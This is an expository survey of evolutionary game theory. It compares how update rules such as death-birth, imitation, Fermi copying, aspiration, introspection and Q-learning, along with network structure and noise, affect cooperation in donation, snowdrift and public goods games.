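Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth threshold with populations of 100 and 500, average degrees from 2 to 10 and a million runs per setting. Their results suggest that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient in a finite population. The simulated threshold is closer to k with 500 players than with 100. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later proved both thresholds without the pair approximation. For any b and c on one side of the threshold, the rule holds above some population size on every regular network with k neighbours. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) show in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that weak selection does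 not favour cooperation under birth-death updating, whatever the initial arrangement of cooperators.

On irregular networks, k can be replaced by the average number of neighbours. In the simulations this works well on random networks and slightly less well on scale-free networks, where a few players have very many links. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) finds that the threshold also depends on how often each player updates. It is close to the average degree if everyone updates equally often, lower if well-connected players update less often than their neighbours, and higher if they update more often. For networks whose links differ in strength but whose players all have the same total link strength, Allen and colleagues replace k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours a player effectively has.

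A network with a lower critical ratio is not always better for cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two irregular networks of 50 players and concludes that the critical ratio alone cannot show which is better for the evolution of cooperation.

Of the assumptions behind these results, weak selection matters most for applying them to people, who may care a great deal about the payoffs. In the 2009 review by Roca and colleagues, a lattice's influence on cooperation weakens steadily as the selection strength of the Fermi rule falls from 10 to 0.01. They conclude that results for strong and weak selection are not comparable.

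### Strong selection on a lattice

A lattice is a regular grid on which each player's neighbours are, for example, the nearest four or eight players. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperation flourishes on a lattice in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in universal defection in a well-mixed population. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. In this game two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone if the other refused. The contrast was puzzling because cooperators survive in the snowdrift game even without a lattice.

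Roca and colleagues traced the contrast to the update rules. Nowak and May had used unconditional imitation, in which each player copies the strategy of his best-paid neighbour if that neighbour earns more than he does. Hauert and Doebeli had used what the review calls the replicator rule, in which a player picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earns more, copies him with a probability proportional to the payoff difference.

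The review simulates both games under both rules with 10,000 players, eight neighbours each and 100 runs per setting, starting with half the players cooperating. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns T, between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns 0 in the prisoner's dilemma or 2 − T in the snowdrift game. Compared with a well-mixed population, the lattice raises cooperation when T is low and lowers it when T is high, and the effect reverses at T ≈ 1.7 under unconditional imitation and T ≈ 1.15 under the replicator rule. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.5, half of a well-mixed population cooperates, so on the lattice more than half cooperate under unconditional imitation and fewer than half under the replicator rule.

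Cooperators survive on a lattice by forming clusters, which grow or shrink at their edges. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a cooperator at a straight boundary with defectors has five cooperating neighbours, and the defector opposite has three. Under unconditional imitation, the defector switches if the cooperator earns more, which in the prisoner's dilemma above means 5 > 3T, or T < 1.67. The boundary cooperators do not switch, because the cooperators behind them have eight cooperating neighbours and earn the most. The boundary therefore advances one row at a time.

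In the donation game, the same comparison is 5b − 8c > 3b, so the boundary advances if b/c > 4, half the ratio that death-birth updating needs under weak selection. On a lattice with four neighbours, with b = 5 and c = 1, a boundary cooperator earns 3b − 4c = 11 and the defector next to it earns 5. The cooperators advance, although they would die out under imitation updating with weak selection.

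Where straight boundaries advance, a three-by-two block of cooperators is enough to take over an eight-neighbour lattice. A large random population almost always contains such a block, so the initial share of cooperators hardly affects the result. Under the replicator rule, boundaries become ragged and clusters grow more slowly, and the initial share affects the result in games with two stable outcomes.

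Under the replicator rule, the lattice has little effect on cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas. It helps cooperation in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if enough others do it, and harms cooperation in the snowdrift game. Both effects are clearest when a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, as happens with six or eight neighbours but not with four. With four neighbours, the lattice gives much the same results as a random network. These links between neighbours preserve the dense patches of cooperators that arise by chance at the start. In a stag hunt, cooperating in a dense patch earns a higher payoff than defecting, so nearby defectors convert, whereas in a snowdrift game defecting earns more, so cooperators convert.

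Best response is a self-directed rule under which a player switches to whatever strategy would earn a higher payoff against his current neighbours. It removes nearly all of these effects. Roca and colleagues find almost the same level of cooperation on random, regular and scale-free networks as in a well-mixed population. In the donation game, a player who stops cooperating saves ck whatever his neighbours do, so everyone defects on any network. The one clear exception is the stag hunt, where a lattice raises cooperation if fewer than half the players cooperate at first and lowers it if more than half do.

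### When the network lowers cooperation

The snowdrift game also shows that copying rules can disagree about the direction of the network's effect under weak selection. Ohtsuki and Nowak give each driver a benefit b if the road is cleared, at a cost c that the two share if both shovel. A well-mixed population settles at a cooperating share of 1 − c/(2b − c). Take k = 4 and b/c = 1.25, for which this share is 33%. Putting the same game on the network gives the following long-run shares:

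| Population and rule | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 33% |
| Network, death-birth | 70% |
| Network, imitation | 55% |
| Network, birth-death or pairwise comparison | 17% |

Under birth-death updating, the network lowers cooperation whenever b/c is below 1.5, whatever the number of neighbours. With k = 4, it eliminates cooperators when b/c is below 7/6. Under death-birth and imitation updating, the network always helps cooperators in this game.

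### Mixing two rules

*Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) shows that mixing two update rules can produce cooperation even when each rule alone leads to full defection. Players follow the replicator rule with probability ρ and unconditional imitation otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma on the eight-neighbour lattice, where a defector earns 1.1 against a cooperator and the cooperator loses 0.7, both pure rules lead to full defection, but almost everyone cooperates for a wide range of intermediate ρ.

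The boundary between clusters again explains the result. With these payoffs, a cooperator at a straight boundary earns 5 − 3 × 0.7 = 2.9 and the defector opposite earns 3.3, so under pure unconditional imitation the boundary freezes. If players occasionally use the replicator rule, some at the boundary switch strategy and make it uneven. At a step in the boundary, a cooperator can have six cooperating neighbours and earn 4.6, while the adjacent defector has four and earns 4.4. Defectors using unconditional imitation then become cooperators, one after another along the boundary. The replicator rule itself does not favour cooperators here, since copying a random neighbour regardless of payoff has the same effect, as long as players do it rarely.

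The way a population mixes update rules also affects cooperation. *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules* (Szolnoki and Danku, 2018) combines death-birth updating with the Fermi rule on a square lattice. If each player draws a rule afresh at every update, choosing death-birth with probability q, even a small q supports cooperation. If instead a fixed fraction q of players always uses death-birth updating and the rest always use the Fermi rule, cooperation survives only when q is high. When death-birth players are few, cooperation collapses among the Fermi players around them, leaving them mostly defectors to copy. They can support each other only once they are numerous enough to form a connected cluster across the lattice.

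The model also has slow learners, who copy under the Fermi rule with only a tenth of the usual probability. Slow learning changes only the speed in a population that uses a single copying rule, but it changes the outcome when rules are drawn afresh. With q = 0.2 and a payoff of 1.3 for defecting against a cooperator, defectors eliminate cooperators among normal learners, but the two coexist among slow learners, who eventually take over the lattice. Slow learning makes effective Fermi updates ten times rarer but doesn't affect death-birth updates, so death-birth updating accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08) = 71% of the effective updates in a population of slow learners, instead of 20%.

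Under weak selection, the effect of mixing update rules can be calculated exactly. *Evolutionary dynamics under periodic switching of update rules on regular networks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) models a whole population that alternates between imitation updating and pairwise comparison. Each phase adds its α times its duration to the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x), so cooperation takes over if the sum over one period is positive. The order of the phases does not affect the final outcome.

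In their example, k = 4, b = 2, c = 0.2 and w = 0.01, which gives α = 0.0034 under imitation updating and −0.0027 under pairwise comparison. With a period of 5 time units, 3 units of imitation and 2 of pairwise comparison add up to +0.0049, and everyone ends up cooperating. With 2 units of imitation and 3 of pairwise comparison, the sum is −0.0012 and everyone ends up defecting. The outcome switches from defection to cooperation when imitation updating takes up about 44% of the time. Because selection is weak, cooperation takes about 900 periods to rise from 10% to 90% even in the favourable case.

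### Letting the rules compete

In all these models, the modeller fixes the update rule or the mixture of rules. In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010), a player who copies a neighbour's strategy also copies the neighbour's update rule. The simulations start with two rules in a population of 5,000 players with six neighbours on average, on networks that range from random to scale-free.

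Under the Moran rule, one of the competing rules, a player copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff. This is death-birth updating under strong selection. It dies out when competing with the replicator rule on every network studied, at every temptation to defect. The level of cooperation is then what the replicator rule supports by itself, which is low on random networks and much higher on scale-free ones.

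So the rule with the lowest threshold in the donation game does not last when players also copy each other's update rules. This is partly because of how often players switch. A player using the death-birth rule copies a neighbour's state, including the neighbour's rule, at every update, whereas a player using the replicator rule copies only a neighbour with a higher payoff, and then only sometimes. Rules that make players switch often therefore tend to lose followers. Cardillo and colleagues regard switching frequency as only one of the causes, and they have not tested all three of their rules together.

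Unconditional imitation does better. When it competes with the death-birth rule on random networks, the population splits into cooperators who use unconditional imitation and defectors who use the death-birth rule. The cooperators survive in compact clusters. A defector outside the clusters typically earns nothing, and so do his defecting neighbours. If he uses unconditional imitation, he does not copy them, because they earn no more than he does. A neighbour who uses the death-birth rule can pass into either state, because that rule does not require a higher payoff. On scale-free networks, the mixture can support more cooperation than unconditional imitation alone when 40% to 80% of the players start with unconditional imitation.

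### Public goods in overlapping groups

Most of these results are for games between pairs. In a public goods game, the network must also define who belongs to which group. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two players. Each link is one group of fixed size, and a player can belong to several groups. A player's payoff is his average over all his groups. To update his strategy, he picks one of these groups, finds its highest earner and copies that player with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

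A defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, but a cooperator can still earn more on average across groups. In the running example with n = 5 and r = 3, suppose a cooperator and a defector share a group that has two cooperators in total, so they earn 0.2 and 1.2 there. If the cooperator's only other group is all cooperators, he earns 2 there and averages 1.1. If the defector's only other group is all defectors, he earns 0 there and averages 0.6. The defector then has a reason to copy the cooperator. Similarly, in death-birth updating, a cooperator can win because of the neighbours he does not share with his rival.

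The multiplier also changes in this model. Each group is either rich, with a high multiplier, or poor, with a low one. After an update, a group's chance of being rich is its fraction of cooperators raised to a power α, which here measures how sensitive the group is to defection. A group of five with one defector becomes or stays rich with probability 0.8 if α = 1 and 0.51 if α = 3. If α = 0, every group becomes rich regardless of behaviour. In the simulations, cooperation responds nonlinearly to this sensitivity. When rich and poor groups have different sensitivities, the two sensitivities affect cooperation unequally, so the level of cooperation depends on whether defection mainly pushes rich groups into poverty or mainly keeps poor groups from recovering.

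## Judging one's own payoff without copying

To copy somebody, a player has to see what that person does and, under most rules, what he earns. Often a player knows only his own income. Under an aspiration rule he compares it with an aspiration level A, the payoff he regards as good enough, and is likely to switch strategy if he earns less. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, give the probability of switching as

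1/(1 + exp(−β(A − own payoff))).

This is the Fermi rule with A in place of the other player's payoff. A player who earns exactly A switches half the time. As β grows, the rule approaches win-stay, lose-shift, in which players always switch when they earn less than A and always stay when they earn more. Players learn nothing about the other strategy before switching to it, and switch only because they are dissatisfied with their current one.

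### The public goods game with an aspiration of 1

Aspiration rules are self-directed, so dx/dt = (1 − x)p − xq, and x comes to rest where the two flows balance:

x/(1 − x) = p/q.

In the running game a defector earns 2.4x on average and a cooperator earns 2.4x − 0.4. With A = 1 and β = 1, defectors switch with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(2.4x − 1)) and cooperators with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(2.4x − 1.4)). The population is at rest when p/q = x/(1 − x). As x rises, p/q falls and x/(1 − x) grows from zero without limit, so there is exactly one rest point, at x = 0.453, and it is stable. Defectors there earn 1.09 and switch with probability 0.48, while cooperators earn 0.69 and switch with probability 0.58.

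Under the Fermi copying rule, the same payoffs and β lead to zero cooperation. Defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators under both rules, but when cooperators become rare, a copying defector rarely meets one to copy. Under the aspiration rule, defectors earn little when few people contribute, so they become dissatisfied. If nobody contributes, a defector who reconsiders starts contributing with probability 0.73.

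Much of the 45% is due to noise, since players who ignore their payoffs altogether (β = 0) end up half and half. The long-run share of cooperators depends on both β and A:

| Selection strength | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| β = 1 | 43% | 45% | 47% |
| β = 10 | 10% | 39% | 50% |

High aspirations bring the share of cooperators close to one half because almost everyone is dissatisfied and keeps switching. With low aspirations, defectors are satisfied, and if β is also high, few of them ever cooperate. With A = 1 and no errors, the outcome depends on how many people cooperate at the start. If more than 58% do, even cooperators earn at least 1, so nobody switches. From any lower start, cooperation settles at 42%, where defectors earn exactly 1.

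In the harvesting game, the same rule leaves about half the players cooperating, but the resource still runs out. Defectors earn more as long as any resource is left, so p/q is below 1 and the share of cooperators settles below one half for every A and β. The resource needs half the players to cooperate to survive when cooperators harvest at a rate of 0.5 and defectors at 1.5. If defectors took only 1.2, the threshold would be 29%, and players with β = 1 would keep the resource alive.

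### Groups of more than two

A finite population under an aspiration rule has no absorbing state, because even where everyone does the same thing somebody may switch. Du and colleagues therefore look at which strategy is commoner in the long-run distribution. Let a_k be a cooperator's payoff and b_k a defector's when k of the other n − 1 group members cooperate. Under weak selection, cooperators are commoner if

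Σ C(n − 1, k)(a_k − b_k) > 0,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n − 1. For copying by pairwise comparison with rare random switches, the condition is Σ(a_k − b_k) > 0, without the weights.

The weights differ because players meet different groups. Under weak selection, each aspiration player is nearly equally likely to cooperate or defect, independently of the others, so evenly mixed groups are the most common. For groups of five, the weights are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Under copying, the population is nearly always all cooperators or all defectors, and the result depends on which strategy takes over more easily. A takeover passes through every number of cooperators between none and all, and each step counts equally.

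In the running public goods example, a_k − b_k is −0.4 for every k, so the sum is negative both with the weights (−6.4) and without them (−2), and cooperators are the minority under both rules. The two conditions are identical for two-player games.

Copying and the aspiration rule can favour different strategies when the payoff difference between contributing and defecting changes sign with the number of other contributors. Suppose each player in a group of five starts with 1 unit, contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, and all five end up with nothing unless at least three contribute. If exactly two others contribute, a player earns 0.9 by contributing and 0 by defecting. If three or four others contribute, defecting earns 0.7 more, and if fewer than two do, everyone gets nothing regardless. The unweighted sum of these differences is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.5, so most players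 defect under copying. Weighting each difference by the number of ways to choose the contributors among the other four players gives 6 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.9, so most players contribute under the aspiration rule.

The reverse happens in a five-player snowdrift game, in which one cooperator is enough to provide a benefit b to everyone and the cooperators share the cost c. Cooperators are in the majority if b/c exceeds 2.3 under copying, but only if it exceeds 6.2 under the aspiration rule. Cooperating improves a player's payoff most when no one else in the group cooperates, which is rare when groups are evenly mixed.

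The aspiration level A does not appear in the weighted condition. For small β, p is about 1/2 + β(A − π_D)/4 and q is about 1/2 + β(A − π_C)/4. Raising A makes both kinds of player switch more often by the same amount, so x stays close to 1/2 + β(π_C − π_D)/8. Du and colleagues show that the condition also holds for any population of more than two players and for any switching function that rises with dissatisfaction and is positive when β = 0. Their calculations with 100 players suggest that it still predicts which strategy is in the majority under strong selection, though the share of cooperators then depends on A.

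### Why networks matter less

On a network, the copying rules gave thresholds that ranged from b/c > k to no threshold at all. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, find a single condition for aspiration rules. In a game between pairs, let strategy 1 earn a against itself and b against strategy 2, and let strategy 2 earn c against strategy 1 and d against itself. Under weak selection, strategy 1 is commoner if

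a + b > c + d.

This holds on every network where each player has at least one neighbour, including networks whose links differ in strength. It also holds when players have different aspiration levels and switching functions.

The result does not depend on the network because aspiration players do not copy their neighbours. Copying makes neighbours more likely to share a strategy, which helps cooperators under some rules. When β = 0, aspiration players switch independently, so a neighbour is equally likely to use either strategy, however many neighbours he has. On average, strategy 1 then earns (a + b)/2 and strategy 2 earns (c + d)/2, and players switch away less often from the strategy that satisfies them more.

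Zhou and colleagues test the condition in simulations with 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks, each with three ways of distributing link strengths. With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, strategy 1 becomes the majority at a = 6 in all nine cases. They also compute the critical value of a for all 112 connected networks of six players. Giving players different switching functions changes this value when players copy others, but not when they follow the aspiration rule.

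This robustness works against cooperation. In the donation game the condition reduces to −2c > 0, which is never true, so cooperators cannot become the majority on any network, whatever the benefit. They can become the majority, however, if defectors aspire to more than cooperators do, by a margin larger than c. In the running public goods game the margin is 0.4, which is enough at any β in a well-mixed population. Apart from that, Zhou and colleagues' results are for weak selection, and they caution that their theory may fail when payoffs matter more.

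### Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate

Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate*, set out to find an aspiration rule under which most players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Leaving errors aside, a rule has to specify an action in four situations: for a cooperator and for a defector, each satisfied or dissatisfied. That makes 16 possible rules. Lim and Wittek impose two requirements:

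- A satisfied player must act differently from a dissatisfied one.
- A satisfied player must defect, because he can then meet his aspiration without paying the cost of cooperating.

Only one rule meets both. Satisfied players defect and dissatisfied players cooperate, whatever they did before.

In a donation game with benefit 1 and cost ρ, a defector earns x, the share of cooperators, and a cooperator earns x − ρ. With Fermi-type errors, the share of cooperators settles near (2 + (A + ρ/2)β)/(4 + β), capped at 1, and cooperators are the majority if A > (1 − ρ)/2. For A = 0.8, ρ = 0.1 and β = 10, about 75% cooperate, compared with 49% under the usual aspiration rule.

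The threshold (1 − ρ)/2 is the average payoff in a population that is half cooperators. Under this rule players cooperate when they are dissatisfied, so cooperators are the majority if the average player in such a population is dissatisfied. In the running public goods example, this average is 1. With β = 1, the rule produces 34% cooperators for A = 0, exactly 50% for A = 1 and 66% for A = 2.

Swapping the two actions, so that satisfied players cooperate and dissatisfied players defect, shows how far the rule itself produces the result. The swapped rule also meets the first requirement. In the same game it gives 84% cooperators for A = 0, 50% for A = 1 and 16% for A = 2, so the aspirations that helped cooperation now harm it. Another check is to give every player the same payoff whatever anyone does. If that payoff is 1 below the aspiration level and β = 1, 73% of players cooperate under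 Lim and Wittek's rule, compared with 50% under the usual aspiration rule.

The result therefore largely follows from the two requirements. The second makes satisfied players defect, and the first then forces dissatisfied players to cooperate, with no separate reason for them to do so. In the running game, a dissatisfied defector who starts contributing loses another 0.4. The rule also implies that cooperation rises with its cost, because a higher cost lowers cooperators' payoffs and so makes them more likely to be dissatisfied.

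Whether people behave this way has to be settled by evidence. Lim and Wittek point to animals that take risks only when they fall short of a target, and to people who try harder after a disappointment. The rule would matter most in the harvesting game, where incomes fall with the resource and low incomes make players cooperate. With A = 1 in normalised units and β = 1, about 70% cooperate and the resource settles near 0.2. In that game scarcity affects players only through their income, whereas under resource-responsive switching they react to the resource itself.

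### Asking what the other strategy would have paid

Marta Couto and colleagues introduced introspection dynamics in 2022. A player compares his payoff with what he would have earned from another strategy had everyone else acted the same, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi function of the difference. With two strategies, this rule is the same as logit choice, in which players choose the better reply with random error.

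In the running game a defector would always earn 0.4 less by cooperating, so p = 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)) and q = 1 − p. The long-run share of cooperators is then p, which is 40% for β = 1 and 2% for β = 10. The aspiration rule gives the same shares when the aspiration level A is very low and a share of one half when A is very high, so at β = 1 the choice of A can move cooperation only between 40% and 50%.

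Other players' choices do not affect the 0.4. Games with this property are called additive. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove that players' long-run choices in these games are independent, like flips of biased coins. *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (2019) predicts that counterfactual reasoning matters little in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where defecting is always the better reply. It predicts a much larger effect in coordination games, where players can ask which of several equilibria gives a higher payoff.

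Introspection can still give the opposite result to copying when contributing raises the contributor's own payoff. With a multiplier of 6 in groups of five, 55% of introspective players cooperate at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10, whereas copying in a population of 20 favours defection.

### Unequal players

The difference between the two kinds of rule grows when players are unequal. In an example from the paper on additive games, three players contribute 1, 2 and 3 units, with multipliers of 1, 3 and 9. They use introspection with β = 2 and also choose at random a fifth of the time. The first contributes 27% of the time, the second 50% and the third 90%. Each unit the third player contributes returns 3 to him, so contributing raises his own payoff. But all three receive the same share of the pot, so if he compared himself with the other two, he would see that players who do not contribute earn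 more.

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove a limit on cooperation under the Moran and Fermi copying rules. They call these rules extrinsic because they depend on how well the current users of each strategy are doing. Under intrinsic rules, such as aspiration and introspection, a player judges only his own payoff. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population, and occasional random switches favour neither action, the long-run share of cooperators under the Moran and Fermi rules cannot exceed one half, however unequal the players are.

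The proof compares the real process with one in which everyone earns the same. In each state, the equal-payoff process gives every player the payoff of the poorest defector. This raises every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so switches to cooperation become at least as likely and switches to defection at most as likely. Neither strategy has an advantage in the equal-payoff process, so half the players there cooperate in the long run. Finally, the proof shows that if two populations receive the same random draws, the one that starts more cooperative never becomes the less cooperative one, so the comparison at each step also holds in the long run.

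Foster and colleagues also compute the long-run share for public goods games with two to eight players, all in one group. The lowest multiplier is 0.5 for every group size, and the highest is one and a half times the group size. This table shows how often cooperators are the majority:

| Rule | Multiplier below group size | Multiplier above group size |
|---|---|---|
| Moran | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi copying | 0% | 0% |
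| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

The missing 10% are probably the cases with β = 0, one of the ten values in the calculations, where exactly half of the players cooperate. So the self-directed rules exceed the ceiling only when contributing is in a player's own interest and there is no dilemma. Under the Fermi rule, the multiplier has no effect because it does not change the payoff gaps within a single group.

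The theorem does not cover clusters on a network, where some cooperators earn more than some defectors. Its definitions also exclude rules that treat the two actions differently for the same payoff, such as Lim and Wittek's, in which a higher income makes a cooperator more likely to switch and a defector less likely.

### Learning from one's own payoff history

Aspiration and introspection use only the latest payoff. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, a player keeps a running estimate Q of what each action is worth in each situation he can recognise. After every round he moves the estimate for the action he took part of the way towards

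payoff + γ × (best estimate in the new situation),

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the future. He then usually chooses the action with the higher estimate and occasionally explores at random.

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places 10,000 such players on a square lattice, each playing with his four neighbours. A player sees whether most of his neighbours cooperate, most defect, or the two are tied, but not what they earn. With γ = 0.9 and 1% exploration, cooperation appears once the multiplier exceeds about 3.29. Under Fermi copying on the same lattice, the threshold is 4.59, or 4.80 if everyone updates at once, as the learners do. The running value of 3 is too low for cooperation under either rule.

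The cooperators are scattered evenly instead of forming clusters as they do under copying. Zheng and colleagues trace this to players who have mostly defecting neighbours. At a multiplier of 3.29, contributing alongside one other contributor earns 0.32, whereas contributing alone loses 0.34. Defecting earns more immediately but tends to return the neighbourhood to having no contributors, which far-sighted players learn to avoid. Cooperation fails if players care little about the future or forget the past quickly.

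This cooperation may not be robust. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that defection is the only best-response equilibrium of Q-learning in the ordinary public goods game. In the donation game they find a second rest point, where the estimated values of both actions are equal and most players cooperate, but only because they explore too little to discover that defecting gives a higher payoff. It exists if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), a condition that almost any b above c meets at 1% exploration. Zheng and colleagues' learners also stay close to equal estimates, so some of their cooperation may have the same cause.

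Geng and colleagues find that cooperation is more stable when players' behaviour changes the game. The multiplier is r_A in a prosperous state and r_B in a degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of defectors, and only a fully cooperating group can restore prosperity. In a group of n, one defection gains the defector 1 − r_A/n now but raises by 1/n the chance of degradation, which lowers each player's payoff by r_A − r_B in the next round. With discount factor γ, cooperation in both states is stable if n < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. For groups of five and multipliers of 4 and 2, γ must exceed 0.5.

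Learning also changes who cooperates on a network. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which players see how many neighbours cooperate. Cooperation is highest with three neighbours on a lattice and with four on a scale-free network. Players with very many neighbours hardly cooperate, whereas such players usually sustain cooperation when players copy others. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline beyond four neighbours to players having to learn about more situations, which keeps them from settling on a stable policy.

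### Mixing copying and self-evaluation

Self-directed players keep bringing both strategies back, so copiers in the same population can always find a cooperator to copy. Suppose a tenth of the players in the running public goods game use the aspiration rule with A = 1 and the rest use Fermi copying, all with β = 1. In the long run, 47% of the aspiration players and 9% of the copiers cooperate, or 13% overall. With equal numbers of each, 46% of the aspiration players and 28% of the copiers cooperate. That is 37% overall, above the 23% midpoint between the cooperation levels of the two pure populations.

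This gain occurs only when copiers cannot sustain cooperation by themselves. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) finds that in a well-mixed population, self-directed players raise cooperation if exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with him, and lower it otherwise. On networks, mixing self-directed players with copiers reduces cooperation near the point where it would begin to break down, because each kind can destroy what sustains cooperation among the other. A likely example is a self-directed player inside a cluster of cooperators who tries defecting and is then copied by his neighbours.

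In the simulations in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019), adding aspiration players to a population of copiers also lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Random switching lowers it further, especially when most players are copiers. The exception is when random switching is frequent and aspirations are low. The mixed population then cooperates more than the weighted average of the pure populations.

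A single player can also combine the two rules. In *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* (2020), a player first checks whether he is satisfied with his own strategy and considers other players' strategies only in a second round. The combined rule is equivalent to a form of death-birth updating, so it is still a copying rule, and a strategy that has died out cannot return.

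In their paper on the ceiling, Foster and colleagues mix Moran copiers with introspective players in a group of eight. When the multiplier is above the group size, enough introspective players raise cooperation above one half. More are needed when copiers respond strongly to payoffs or introspective players respond weakly. When the multiplier is below the group size, introspective players reduce cooperation, since each correctly works out that contributing lowers its own payoff.

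## Three kinds of random error in strategy choice

Models differ in the kind of random error they let players make. A player may copy someone who earns less, choose the worse of two options after weighing both, or occasionally try a strategy at random, without regard to payoffs. Modellers call all three noise, and they usually use the same symbol, β, for errors in copying and errors in choosing. In the public goods game used as the running example, the three kinds of error lead to different levels of cooperation.

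### Copying, choosing and exploring

Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying a cooperator minus the probability of copying a defector is −tanh(0.2β) in the running game, so

dx/dt = −tanh(0.2β) x(1 − x).

This is negative for every β above zero and every mixed population, so cooperators die out. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki derive the same equation for a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* and find that cooperators become extinct at any noise level.

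Logit choice puts the error into the player's own judgement. He considers what each strategy would earn him, adds a random amount to each payoff and takes the larger total. The random amounts can stand for miscalculation or for tastes that an observer cannot see. If they follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the double exponential distribution, he cooperates with probability

exp(βπ_C)/(exp(βπ_C) + exp(βπ_D)) = 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)),

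where a larger β means smaller random amounts. With two strategies, logit choice is the same rule as introspection, so a defector can become a cooperator without meeting one. Since p and q add up to 1, the flow (1 − x)p − xq simplifies to

dx/dt = p − x.

Cooperation therefore settles at x = p from any starting point. That is 40% for β = 1, 12% for β = 5 and 0.03% for β = 20.

Random exploration, which biologists call mutation, ignores payoffs altogether. Suppose players follow the replicator equation, but each also switches to the other strategy at a small rate μ. Defectors then turn into cooperators at the rate μ(1 − x) and cooperators into defectors at the rate μx, which gives

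dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x).

With μ = 0.01, the rest point solves 0.4x² − 0.42x + 0.01 = 0, so the share of cooperators x is 2.4%. Exploration adds cooperators at a rate of about 0.01 and copying removes 40% of all cooperators per unit of time, which gives a similar estimate of 0.01/0.4 = 2.5%. If exploring players chose between the two strategies by coin toss, they would keep their current strategy half the time, and the share would be 1.2%.

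| Source of error | dx/dt in the public goods game | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (Fermi rule) | −tanh(0.2β) x(1 − x) | 0 for every β above zero |
| Choosing (logit) | 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)) − x | 40% (β = 1), 12% (β = 5), 0.03% (β = 20) |
| Exploring | −0.4x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x) | 0.25% (μ = 0.001), 2.4% (μ = 0.01), 19% (μ = 0.1) |

Copying errors start to affect the level of cooperation once another process supplies cooperators. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* combines the Fermi rule with exploration in one equation. With the running payoffs and μ = 0.01, it gives about 5% cooperators for β = 1 and 1% for β = 10. Copying is noisier at β = 1, so players are slower to abandon the cooperation that exploration keeps reintroducing.

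In the harvesting game, copying errors leave cooperation at the level it had when the resource ran out, whereas logit choice and exploration bring it to one half. Logit players, like aspiration players, cooperate less than half the time while any of the resource is left, which is too little to sustain it. Once it is gone, they choose either strategy with equal probability. If defectors took only 1.2 instead of 1.5, both logit choice and exploration would preserve some of the resource. Logit players with β = 1 would settle at 48% cooperation and R = 0.13, while copiers who explore at the rate 0.01 would settle at 32% and R = 0.02.

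### Contributions as costly mistakes

In the running game, the gap of 0.4 does not depend on what others do, so a player's logit probability is easy to calculate. In most games, however, each player's payoffs depend on how often the others err. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined a quantal response equilibrium as a state in which everyone's choice probabilities follow from expected payoffs that in turn follow from those probabilities. As errors vanish, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, though some Nash equilibria can't be reached in this way.

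In *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) apply the idea to experiments in which people can give any part of their money. Giving an amount y has a net cost of (1 − m)y, where m is the giver's return from each unit given (0.6 in the running game). The probability of giving y is proportional to exp(−β(1 − m)y), so small gifts are more common than large ones. With one unit to give and the running payoffs, the average gift is 47% for β = 1, 34% for β = 5 and 12% for β = 20. These averages are much higher than the shares of cooperators in the all-or-nothing game, especially at high β, because a player who can give a small amount by mistake loses little money.

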